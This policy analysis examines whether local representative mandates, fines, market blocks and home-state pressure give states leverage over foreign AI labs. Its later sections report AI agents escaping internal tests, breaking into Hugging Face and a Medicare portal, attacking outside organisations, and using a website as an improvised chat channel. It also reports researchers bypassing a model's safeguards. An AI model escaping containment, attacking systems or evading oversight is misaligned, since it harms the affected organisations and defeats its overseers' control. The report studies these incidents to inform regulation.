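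The rule may not apply to most frontier labs. The ministry's guide limits it to services that mainly let users interact with one another, and excludes search engines. Grok falls within it because X is a social network, but a stand-alone chatbot probably does not. According to Bar and Bench (2026), amendments in force since 20 February 2026 extend the wider rules to AI-generated content. DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) explains that services offering tools to make such content must label it. The requirement to appoint the three officers still seems to depend on whether a chatbot developer counts as a social media company.

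If a state did apply such a rule to a lab, the employees it could reach would mostly work in sales or policy. A sales manager in Delhi can forward an order and urge headquarters to comply, but cannot retrain a model or rerun its safety tests. The effect of threatening that manager would depend heavily on what the order required. The times below are rough estimates.

| Order to the lab | Time needed at headquarters | How officials could check |
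|---|---|---|
| Block a topic or a user in the country | Hours or days | Try the service |
| Hand over a user's conversations | Days | Compare with the user's own device, if they have it |
| Supply existing safety test results | Days or weeks | Ask experts to look for gaps |
| Run new tests or retrain the model | Weeks or months | Inspect the lab or test the new model |

A company whose employee is threatened will look for the quickest way to get that person out of danger. For a lab, that probably means adding a filter for one country, handing over the data or withdrawing the service. Personal threats would therefore work best for censorship and surveillance, where the hostage objection is most serious, and worst for the testing and training that AI safety rules are meant to improve. They could also make safety regulation harder, since a lab might move abroad the policy staff who explain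 its systems to local officials.

A host state could match a local employee's liability more closely to what they control by requiring the lab to give a resident officer the power to suspend its model in that country. The officer could then fairly answer for ignoring a lawful suspension order, though not for how the lab trained the model. But a government that wanted the chatbot offline during an election would also have a specific person to pressure.

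## How companies and their home governments push back

A company can also resist without keeping staff in the country whom officials could threaten. It can remove its servers, block local users, hold back a product, or name a representative that knows little about its business. Critics suspected the last of these when companies with Korean subsidiaries named law firms as their representatives instead. A company's home government may also step in, as the US government has done repeatedly since 2025.

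### Leaving, or holding a product back

In April 2022 CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, ordered VPN providers to record their customers' names, physical addresses and IP addresses and keep the records for five years. Several of the largest providers advertise that they keep no such records. ExpressVPN removed its Indian servers in early June, and Surfshark and NordVPN soon did the same.

These companies kept serving their Indian customers. ExpressVPN, for example, still offered Indian internet addresses through servers in Singapore and Britain. Customers noticed little change, but India had fewer servers within its jurisdiction. The order also required companies to name a contact person for the agency, but the providers' public objections were to the record-keeping.

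Companies have left South Korea over costs. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) reports that global platforms moved many of their servers to neighbouring countries to avoid the fees Korean telecoms companies charge for carrying traffic. The streaming site Twitch closed its Korean business in February 2024 and blamed the same fees.

Exits caused by a local presence duty are much harder to find. X's closure of its Brazilian office comes closest, but X was reacting to a threat to arrest its representative. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, some American newspapers blocked European readers. They may have needed a representative, but the regulation also imposed many costlier duties. Companies that decide never to enter a market leave no record, so the true number of companies deterred could be higher.

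AI developers have more often delayed products in the EU than left it.

| Product | First released elsewhere | Released in the EU | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, in a limited form | Ireland's regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts |
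| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple blamed EU competition rules |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excludes people and companies based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |

The duty to appoint a representative caused none of these delays, because Google, Meta and Apple already had Irish subsidiaries and did not need one. The delays may have given regulators some influence, since Google added privacy information and controls before it released Bard in the EU. But companies also have commercial reasons to release products in stages, and blaming regulation helps them lobby against it.

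Excluding the EU in a model's licence, as Meta has done, is easier than blocking users there. Europeans can still find copies of the weights. The exclusion may also spare the developer some duties under the AI Act if another company builds the model into a product for the EU.

Companies do not always follow through on threats to leave a market, so threats are weaker evidence than actual departures. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Meta warned investors in 2022 that it might withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe over limits on data transfers, but it stayed.

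### What trade agreements forbid

Some host states have promised in trade agreements not to demand a local office. Under Article 12.5 of the US–Korea agreement, neither country may require companies to open or keep an office or a company on its territory, or to be based there, as a condition of selling services across the border (International Trade Administration, *Cross-Border Trade in Services*, 2023). Article 15.6 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) has nearly the same wording (International Trade Administration, 2023). So does the CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Vietnam and the UK.

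Each agreement allows exceptions. Under Article 12.6 of the US–Korea agreement, a country can keep existing rules that it lists in an annex and reserve whole sectors for future rules. In its agreement with Canada, for example, South Korea lists a rule that construction firms must open a Korean office before they sign their first contract, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Schedule of Korea*. South Korea's AI law is too new to count as an existing rule under the US agreement, which took effect in 2012. South Korea would have to rely on a reserved sector, or on the agreement's general exception for measures needed to enforce laws on matters such as privacy and safety.

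A local representative mandate may not need an exception if it lets a foreign company hire a Korean law firm, because the company doesn't have to open an office there. Even the trade association CCIA accepts a flexible agent rule, but it objects to making companies use their own subsidiaries. CCIA's *Comments on Korea's Proposed Amendments to the Electronic Commerce Act* (2024) argues that a company may use a Korean subsidiary for some services but sell others entirely from abroad. In its view, forcing the subsidiary to handle disputes over the services sold from abroad would probably violate Article 12.5.

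One weakness in that argument is that a rule that applies only to companies with a subsidiary does not force a company to establish one, and a company could close its subsidiary and hire a law firm instead. CCIA's argument about agents that must resolve customers' complaints themselves is more persuasive, because a company might need Korean staff to do that. CCIA notes that earlier Korean laws treated agents as messengers.

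Other American companies have taken a harder line. In March 2025, an industry coalition told the US Trade Representative that the local representative requirement in South Korea's telecoms law was itself inconsistent with the agreement, according to The Korea Times' *US industry group calls on USTR to urge Korea retract online platform* (2025). No trade panel seems to have settled the question.

If CCIA is right, the requirements least likely to breach the clauses are also those that give a state the least leverage. A rule that a company can meet by hiring a firm to forward letters is probably lawful, but one that requires a subsidiary or resident employee is open to challenge. South Korea's AI law currently accepts any representative who can deal with officials in Korean. The bill that would make companies name their Korean subsidiaries first would bring the law's legality into dispute.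 India's rule on resident officers and Russia's on local offices seem to conflict more clearly with the clauses, but neither country belongs to any of the three agreements.

The US–Korea agreement leaves more room for financial pressure. It does not completely ban rules that require foreign companies to post a bond or other financial security. South Korea could ask AI developers to deposit money against future fines, provided that it treated American companies no worse than Korean ones in similar circumstances. South Korea can also hold up payments abroad to enforce a court order, if it does so fairly and without discrimination.

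Companies cannot enforce Article 12.5 themselves because the chapter excludes lawsuits by investors, so they have to persuade their government to bring a case. The United States has no comparable trade agreement with the EU, so it could not use such a clause against the AI Act's requirement to appoint a representative.

CCIA also argues that South Korea's AI law could be discriminatory. It expects the computing threshold for the law's safety duties to cover mainly American developers, which it says could conflict with South Korea's commitments under the US agreement and World Trade Organization rules. But the threshold is the same for every developer, so a Korean or Chinese lab that trained a large enough system would have to meet the same duties.

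### American tariffs, sanctions and visa bans

The US government has relied more on economic threats than on these clauses. In August 2025, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory.

Canada gave way fastest, dropping its tax on large technology companies in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and just before the first payments were due. A tax is easier to abandon than a safety or privacy law, because dropping it for better trade terms doesn't leave anyone less protected.

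Brazil changed less despite facing more pressure. In July 2025 the US government revoked the visa of Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice who had suspended X and Rumble. It then froze any US assets he had and barred Americans from doing business with him. Trump also added 40 percentage points to the tariff on many Brazilian goods, bringing it to 50%. He cited Brazil's orders to American platforms and its prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro.

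The American measures produced no visible retreat by Brazil on blocking Rumble or requiring legal representatives. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro despite them in September. In November Trump exempted coffee, beef and other foods from the extra tariff, and in December the US government lifted the sanctions on Moraes. Brazil's lower house had just voted to shorten Bolsonaro's sentence, which may have helped, but that concession did not concern platforms. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the extra tariff did not authorise tariffs. Around then, Brazil's regulator was working to restore its block on Rumble, and the government later ordered internet companies to keep a legal representative in the country.

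The EU has also continued to enforce its platform rules. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US government banned five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. The bans did not stop the Commission from opening a new investigation of X in January 2026 over its chatbot Grok, but they may worry campaigners and researchers who work in the United States.

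It is harder to tell whether the US government influenced the EU's decision to postpone parts of the AI Act. American companies wanted a delay, but so did large European ones, including the French developer Mistral. The 2026 amendments left the representative duty for general-purpose models unchanged.

In a trade deal announced in November 2025, South Korea pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. It also promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital laws, a commitment that the US Trade Representative repeated to Congress the following March, according to The Asia Business Daily's *USTR*. The think tank ITIF accuses South Korea of breaking that promise within months by moving aggressively against Coupang, an online retailer listed in New York.

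South Korea strengthened its representative rules despite the promise. The privacy regulator kept its April 2026 deadline for naming subsidiaries, and in October parliament let officials restrict games companies that appoint no representative. South Korea is deferring most fines under its AI law, as CCIA had asked, but Korean companies wanted relief too. Mok cites a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in which 98% had no system for complying with the law. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but the government also had a domestic reason for it.

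The US Trade Representative's 2026 report has ten pages on South Korean trade barriers, three more than the year before, and adds complaints about government purchases of AI infrastructure, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*. The US government can still impose tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act if it finds that another country has treated American companies unfairly.

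These cases are too few and varied to give a success rate. The US government secured a quick concession on a tax and a general promise from South Korea, but it did not stop any of these host states from enforcing its main platform or representative rules. It may have had more effect by deterring governments from proposing laws, but that would be hard to detect.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

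The US government can also cut off a host state's access to the technology. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend software against attacks.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

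Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) gives a second explanation, citing a report by the news site Semafor that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access.

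American users regained access first. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. At that point Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international partners could use Mythos.

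Anthropic made concessions to get the order lifted. It agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to important new models and to provide staff and computing power for testing them.

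Many regulators would like a foreign lab to make commitments like these. The US government obtained them in under three weeks because Anthropic's headquarters, most of its assets and its senior staff are within US jurisdiction. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied the same day.

Foreign governments had little influence over the outcome. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, while EU officials negotiated with the White House rather than with Anthropic. In South Korea, the government's internet security agency, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom lost access to Mythos before they had properly started using it. Anthropic opened its Seoul office during the cut-off, and Lee Na-yeon reports that one of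 the company's founders missed the opening because it had sent him to Washington to deal with the order. The Korean subsidiary that Anthropic later named as its representative could have passed on a complaint but had no power to restore the service.

European politicians called the order a "kill switch", but Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it was not aimed at Europe. By his account, officials first asked Anthropic to voluntarily withdraw Fable for everyone. When Anthropic refused, they used export controls, which distinguish between Americans and foreigners, because no other law let them act as quickly. The models also went offline for Americans, which makes it less likely that the order was meant to punish Europe.

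This reading fits the evidence up to 26 June. The decision to restore Mythos to American organisations first weakens it slightly, though officials may have found those organisations easier to vet. Either way, Christakis accepts that other countries' dependence on American models is real, because one government's decision removed them everywhere at short notice. Anthropic was not the only company affected, as OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners in the same month at the US government's request.

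### Why a threat to block loses force

A host state's threat to block a model assumes that the developer could otherwise keep selling it there. The June order showed that the home state can end those sales regardless of what the developer and the host state want. The larger market in the first section's invented example, where local profit is €100 million and complying costs €5 million, shows how this can weaken a block. Amounts below are also in millions of euros.

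| Situation | Total threat | Cost of complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10.75 | 5 | complies |
| One-in-five chance that the home state ends sales anyway | 8.75 | 5 | complies |
| Fear of retaliation halves the chance that the host state blocks | 5.75 | 5 | complies |
| As above, and the home state imposes a cost of 1 for complying | 5.75 | 6 | does not comply |

Uncertainty about supply makes only a modest difference on its own. The company stops complying when its home state both deters the host state from blocking and penalises the company for obeying. The June order did neither, because it concerned American security, not a foreign regulation. But foreign officials now know that the US government can cut off a model within hours, and they have to consider that before provoking a dispute.

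Blocking a model also hurts the host state more as its companies come to rely on it. Mythos was valuable to foreign banks and infrastructure operators because it could find weaknesses in their software before attackers did. Christakis criticises Europeans who said they were better off without it, since giving it up would weaken their defences. A government that blocked such a model would weaken its own country's defences in the same way.

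A state with home-grown models would lose less by blocking foreign ones, so its threat to block them would be more believable. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said after the order that countries would be making a mistake by not diversifying (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). French politicians called for more support for Mistral. The Commission used the episode to argue for greater technological independence, but insisted that security measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

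Some of these plans were already under way. The EU's Technological Sovereignty Package, which the Commission also unveiled in June, would grade the independence of cloud and AI systems on four levels. It is meant to ensure that no supplier can switch off sensitive public services, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. A package of this size takes months to prepare, so the Anthropic order probably strengthened support for it but did not cause it.

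South Korea has a programme to develop its own leading models. In August its new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, warned that export controls could return at any time and said the country had to keep the ability to build such models. He also wanted to review whether the programme was still viable (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told Nam that replacing the leading foreign models would be extremely difficult. He suggested that South Korea use its strength in chip manufacturing to bargain for access instead.

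Most other countries cannot bargain with chips, and many need American permission to buy them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Deliveries to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. The rule doesn't mention platform disputes, and its stated purpose is to keep chips from reaching China. But a Brazilian company that wants to train an alternative to American models may now need a US licence for its chips, while an American company building a data centre in Brazil may not.

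Downloaded weights protect better against a cut-off, because neither a developer nor its government can recall them. But a government that adopts them to protect its supply can no longer ask the developer to withdraw a dangerous model.

### How China protects its companies

China has protected its companies mainly by restricting foreign access to evidence. Its order in the Nuctech case is the clearest example. Since 2021 its Data Security Law has also forbidden organisations in the country, including AI developers, to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

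The Chinese government did less when other countries restricted DeepSeek. In February 2025 its foreign ministry objected to governments treating trade and technology as security issues, and said China never requires companies to collect data illegally. The government does not seem to have imposed tariffs or sanctions on Italy or South Korea over DeepSeek, and there is no public sign that it stopped the company from making the changes South Korea's privacy regulator wanted.

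China may have had little to retaliate over, since the restrictions probably cost DeepSeek little revenue. It could respond more forcefully if a host state threatened a Chinese developer that earns a lot of revenue abroad. The Chinese government could also cut off access to a model that runs on servers in China, as the US government did with Anthropic's, but not to weights that people have already downloaded.

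Control over evidence matters most when a regulator needs a company's internal records. DeepSeek could add a training opt-out for Koreans without sending records abroad. But a Korean official who wanted server logs to confirm that DeepSeek had deleted old prompts might need the Chinese government's approval as well as DeepSeek's cooperation. A European regulator that asked for safety test records could face the same obstacle, even if the developer had a representative in Brussels.

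## What the record predicts for frontier AI labs

To hold a frontier lab to account, a host state needs documents showing how the lab tests its models, prompt reports of serious incidents, access for independent evaluators, and corrections to faulty models. For some risks, it may also want to limit how the lab trains a model or uses it internally. A representative can hand over some of the documents itself, but everything else depends on people at headquarters and what they stand to lose by refusing.

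### What a representative can deliver

The table sets each need against the European Commission's powers under the AI Act.

| What the state needs | What a representative can do | The Commission's matching power |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Hand over the file it keeps, and ask the lab for anything else | Request information (Article 91) |
| Prompt incident reports | Forward what the lab tells it | Fine a lab that fails to report (Articles 55 and 101) |
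| Access for evaluators | Pass on the request | Evaluate the model (Article 92) |
| Correction of a model | Pass on the request | Request that the lab reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model (Article 93) |
| Limits on training or internal use | Pass on the request | Disputed, because the Act exempts research and testing before release |

The mandate does improve regulators' access to documents. Article 54 requires the representative to keep a copy of the technical documentation, so the AI Office could still get it if a lab stopped answering. But the lab writes that documentation and doesn't have to include the raw logs that would show whether it is accurate.

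The representative knows only what the lab tells it about incidents, because a firm in Dublin cannot see a test go wrong on a server in Texas. Evaluators also need technical access that only the lab's engineers can give. CMS's summary of the draft evaluation rules lists access to programming interfaces, source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure.

Training and internal use are the hardest activities for a host state to influence. A lab can use a model internally for months before anyone abroad sees it. If the state blocked the lab's public chatbot, the lab would lose money but could continue training.

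### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to *EU begins enforcing AI Act*, these powers cover any developer that makes a model available in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

The Commission usually starts by asking for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said some went to developers of the most advanced models. The requests covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they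 comply with copyright rules. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

If documents do not show whether a developer has complied, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August, cover how developers must provide access and how they can respond to preliminary findings before a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office also asked for expert advice on "embedded" evaluations. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit could not thoroughly check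 every major release, so it will probably rely on what developers and outside experts tell it.

The Commission can then ask a developer to fix a problem, restrict its model or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that refuses, or that denies access for an evaluation, risks a fine under Article 101.

The Commission can legally use all of these powers without a representative, because it can write directly to the developer. A representative mainly gives the Commission a second address to write to, which matters most when the developer has no office in the EU and does not answer email.

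A more serious weakness of the power to restrict a model is that Article 93 relies on the developer to carry out the restriction. If the developer refuses, the Commission needs someone else to cut off access. EU product safety law lets authorities require internet companies to restrict access to a website, but only if the risk is serious and there is no other effective remedy. The AI Act gives the AI Office similar powers over a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, so the Commission could probably have a dangerous one blocked.

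### Which developers have someone in the EU

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have Irish subsidiaries. A subsidiary does not automatically remove the duty to appoint a representative, because the American parent may still be the company that places the model on the market. But the parent can appoint its subsidiary at almost no cost.

Chinese developers vary more in their EU presence. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, sells cloud computing from data centres in Germany, and ByteDance has a large Irish subsidiary through TikTok. DeepSeek hired the Vienna firm Prighter in 2025 as its representative under the GDPR. That appointment does not satisfy the AI Act, which requires a separate written mandate with different tasks. Prighter is clearly keeping track of the AI rules, since its founder, Mätzler, wrote about the AI Office's first requests, but there is no public sign that DeepSeek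 has extended the firm's mandate to cover them.

Without a public register, outsiders cannot tell which developers have appointed an AI Act representative. The AI Office can ask each developer, and it could publish the answers. Customers could then check whether a supplier has a representative, and researchers could calculate the share of developers that have one.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

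In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A rule requiring OpenAI to name a local representative would have added little in Australia, because the government already had ways to contact the company. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it would open a Sydney office, and that December it agreed with the Australian company NextDC to plan a large data centre in the city. By the following June, it almost certainly had staff in the country who could have contacted the government.

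A duty to report would have been more relevant. Australia's data breach rules mainly require an organisation to give notice when someone gets into personal data it holds. Here an Australian public body held the data, and the company responsible for the intruder was a third party. A new rule could require a developer to tell a system's owner and the government within a few days of discovering that its agent had entered the system without permission.

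Even that rule would help only once the developer knew about the breach. If OpenAI did not discover it until September, a three-day deadline would not have helped, and a duty to monitor agents during tests would have been more useful. If OpenAI knew in June, the deadline could have meant Australia was told almost three months earlier. In either case, a representative could not have shortened the wait unless headquarters had told it about the breach.

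Information Age reported in November that the Australian government was planning tougher AI rules. A local representative mandate would be most useful to Australia as part of a reporting law, where it would identify the person who must file the report. The government would still need a way to punish late reports. This would be easier with OpenAI, because it has a local business, than with a developer that has no Australian staff or assets.

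### The EU's questions about escaped agents

The EU faces a similar problem with better legal tools. On 16 July 2026 the hosting platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and had escaped during an internal test. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

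OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. But according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. The report may have arrived after the post, or Benifei may not have known about the report.

OpenAI filed no formal report on two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. In the other, they targeted RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software. Independent researchers disclosed the second incident in September, four months after it happened, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests the company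 may interpret the reporting duty narrowly.

The EU AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is unclear how serious an incident has to be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future escapes may not be. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a report whenever a model gets out of its test environment, whatever damage it does, which would also inform the AI Office of near misses.

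OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

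On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

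Representatives seem to have played no visible part in this. The Commission already knew how to reach both companies. A representative's duty to check the developer's compliance and resign over violations could matter more, since an escape is a good reason to ask whether the lab had properly assessed its risks. But a representative who resigned would notify the AI Office, not the public, so the lack of news about a resignation proves little.

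### Whether the research exemption covers an escape

The Commission's biggest obstacle is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly excludes this activity. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. A Commission official replied that the AI Office would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

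Scannell's reading of the Act is better when nobody outside the lab can use the model. An accident can cause harm in Europe even if the developer has placed nothing on the European market. The Act excludes real-world testing from the exemption, but that phrase more naturally describes a planned trial than a test that got out of control.

The Commission's case is stronger if a model was already on the EU market. The models behind the Hugging Face breach included GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model. If OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market before the breach, an exemption for testing before release would not obviously apply to it. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risks of a model it was selling, without having to prove that the escape itself was a kind of release. This argument would not work for the unreleased model.

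Press descriptions of the Commission's powers can hide this difficulty. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It may be able to do so with a developer's cooperation, but if Scannell is right, it could not punish a lab for unsafe internal tests. This dispute matters far more to accountability than who receives the Commission's letters, because if the exemption applies, the expected fine for those tests is zero, even for a developer with a representative and billions of euros in European sales.

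### Applying the decision rule to three developers

This section applies the decision rule from the start of this report to a US lab with European subsidiaries and large sales, a Chinese lab that serves Europeans through an app, and a developer that only publishes weights. The figures are invented and are in millions of euros. The comparison assumes that each developer owes the duties and would face the same total threat whichever duty it broke.

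| | US lab | Chinese lab | Weights-only developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 300 | 15 | 15 |
| Chance of a fine | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Share collectible | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Threat from the fine | 54 | 0.225 | 0.0375 |
| Local profit | 1,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Chance of restriction | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Threat from restriction | 20 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total threat | 74 | 0.625 | 0.0375 |
| Names a representative (cost 0.05) | yes | yes | no |
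| Supplies documents and incident reports (cost 5) | yes | no | no |
| Delays or retrains a model (cost 100) | no | no | no |

The fine matters more to the US lab than the possible loss of the market, because the lab has European assets and the Commission is unlikely to ban a product that so many European businesses use. The opposite was true for the smaller companies in the first section. Raising the chance of a fine from 0.2 to 0.3 would lift the total threat to 101, enough to make the lab delay or retrain the model. The Commission could change this lab's behaviour more by winning a case against it than by strengthening its representative's duties.

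The Chinese lab would need about €24 million in local profit before it supplied the documents. Even if a fine were certain, the threat to the weights-only developer would reach only 0.75, which is enough to make it name a representative but not supply the documents.

These results are only a starting point, because the rule leaves out reputation and future sales, and it wrongly predicted that DeepSeek would ignore South Korea's privacy regulator. The predictions below run to the end of 2027. They are inferred from the cases as well as the arithmetic, and their probabilities are rough judgments.

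#### A US lab with subsidiaries and large sales

Frontier AI labs will very probably (about 95%) name a representative in the EU, where they already have companies they can appoint. OpenAI met a Korean privacy deadline a day early, and Anthropic filed under South Korea's AI law while the government was deferring fines. Evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had sold a new model in the EU without a representative would count strongly against this prediction.

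Frontier AI labs will probably comply only partly with their substantive duties. They will answer formal requests, supply documents and report their most obvious incidents, but will interpret unclear duties narrowly. There is perhaps a one in four chance that one of them will delay a major model or change how it trains one mainly because of a demand from the Commission. OpenAI's record supports this forecast. In Italy it made changes that were fairly easy to make, and in 2026 it reported the Hugging Face breach but not the RubyGems incident.

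The EU would show more leverage than this prediction allows if a lab postponed a worldwide release and publicly attributed the delay to a specific Commission request, and less if a lab ignored a formal request and accepted the fine. General safety improvements would be hard to attribute to the EU, because the labs are also under pressure at home. The Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. The leaders of several labs had agreed in September to strengthen their safety work.

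#### A Chinese lab serving users through an app

A lab with little European business will probably wait until a regulator tells it to name a representative, then do so quickly. It has about a 75% chance of complying within three months of a specific order. DeepSeek hired a firm within a week of an order from Greece, and named a Korean agent ten days after Korea's regulator first wrote to it. This prediction would be too pessimistic if several Chinese labs had already appointed AI Act representatives without being asked, and too optimistic if a lab ignored a direct order while continuing to offer its app.

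A Chinese lab will probably change its app, for example by adding a privacy setting, in markets it wants to keep. It is much less likely to let foreign evaluators examine its servers or hand over detailed records of its safety tests. There is perhaps a 15% chance that a Chinese lab will do either for the European Commission by the end of 2027. DeepSeek's changes in South Korea were mostly visible in the app, and China's Data Security Law could delay the release of internal records. A published Commission evaluation done with a lab's full cooperation would be good evidence against this forecast.

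A larger Chinese developer with data centres and paying customers in Europe, such as Alibaba, is in some ways more like the US lab than like DeepSeek, because it has assets that the Commission can reach. Its home government may still block access to evidence.

#### A developer that only publishes weights

The AI Act's open-source exemption covers many foreign developers of open-source models, but not those with the most capable models. If one of those developers has no European business, it probably has no more than a 30% chance of naming a representative without a specific demand. It earns little or nothing from European users, and no public register would show that it had failed to name one.

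A developer could also try to stay outside the law's scope. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct on the line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. Its framework covers how companies might keep an activity out of the AI Act's scope, qualify for an exemption or influence which category the activity falls into. A developer might exclude Europeans from its licence, as Meta did with some Llama models, or argue that a model falls below the threshold for systemic risk.

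A developer that only releases weights and has no European sales may choose to publish safety documentation because openness attracts users. But it will almost certainly be unable to correct every copy of a model after release, even if its representative asks it to. The Commission's best chance to influence it is before the weights are public. If such a developer delayed a release at the Commission's request and let evaluators test the model first, that would refute the prediction that a mandate gives the EU almost no leverage over it.

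### What smaller states can do together

Most host states can threaten a lab with much less than the EU can. In the first section's smaller market, the total threat was €2.75 million and complying cost €5 million. Two such states with identical rules would pose a combined threat of €5.5 million. The developer would then comply, because the same €5 million set of changes would satisfy both states.

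This advantage depends on the states wanting the same thing. If each demands a different document or age check, the developer's costs rise along with the threat it faces. The states must also be willing to act together even when doing so hurts them. Each would prefer the others to block a useful model while its own companies kept using it, and the developer's home government could offer one of them a better trade deal to drop out. The EU partly solves this by giving the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A looser group of states would need to agree in advance on when they would all restrict a model.

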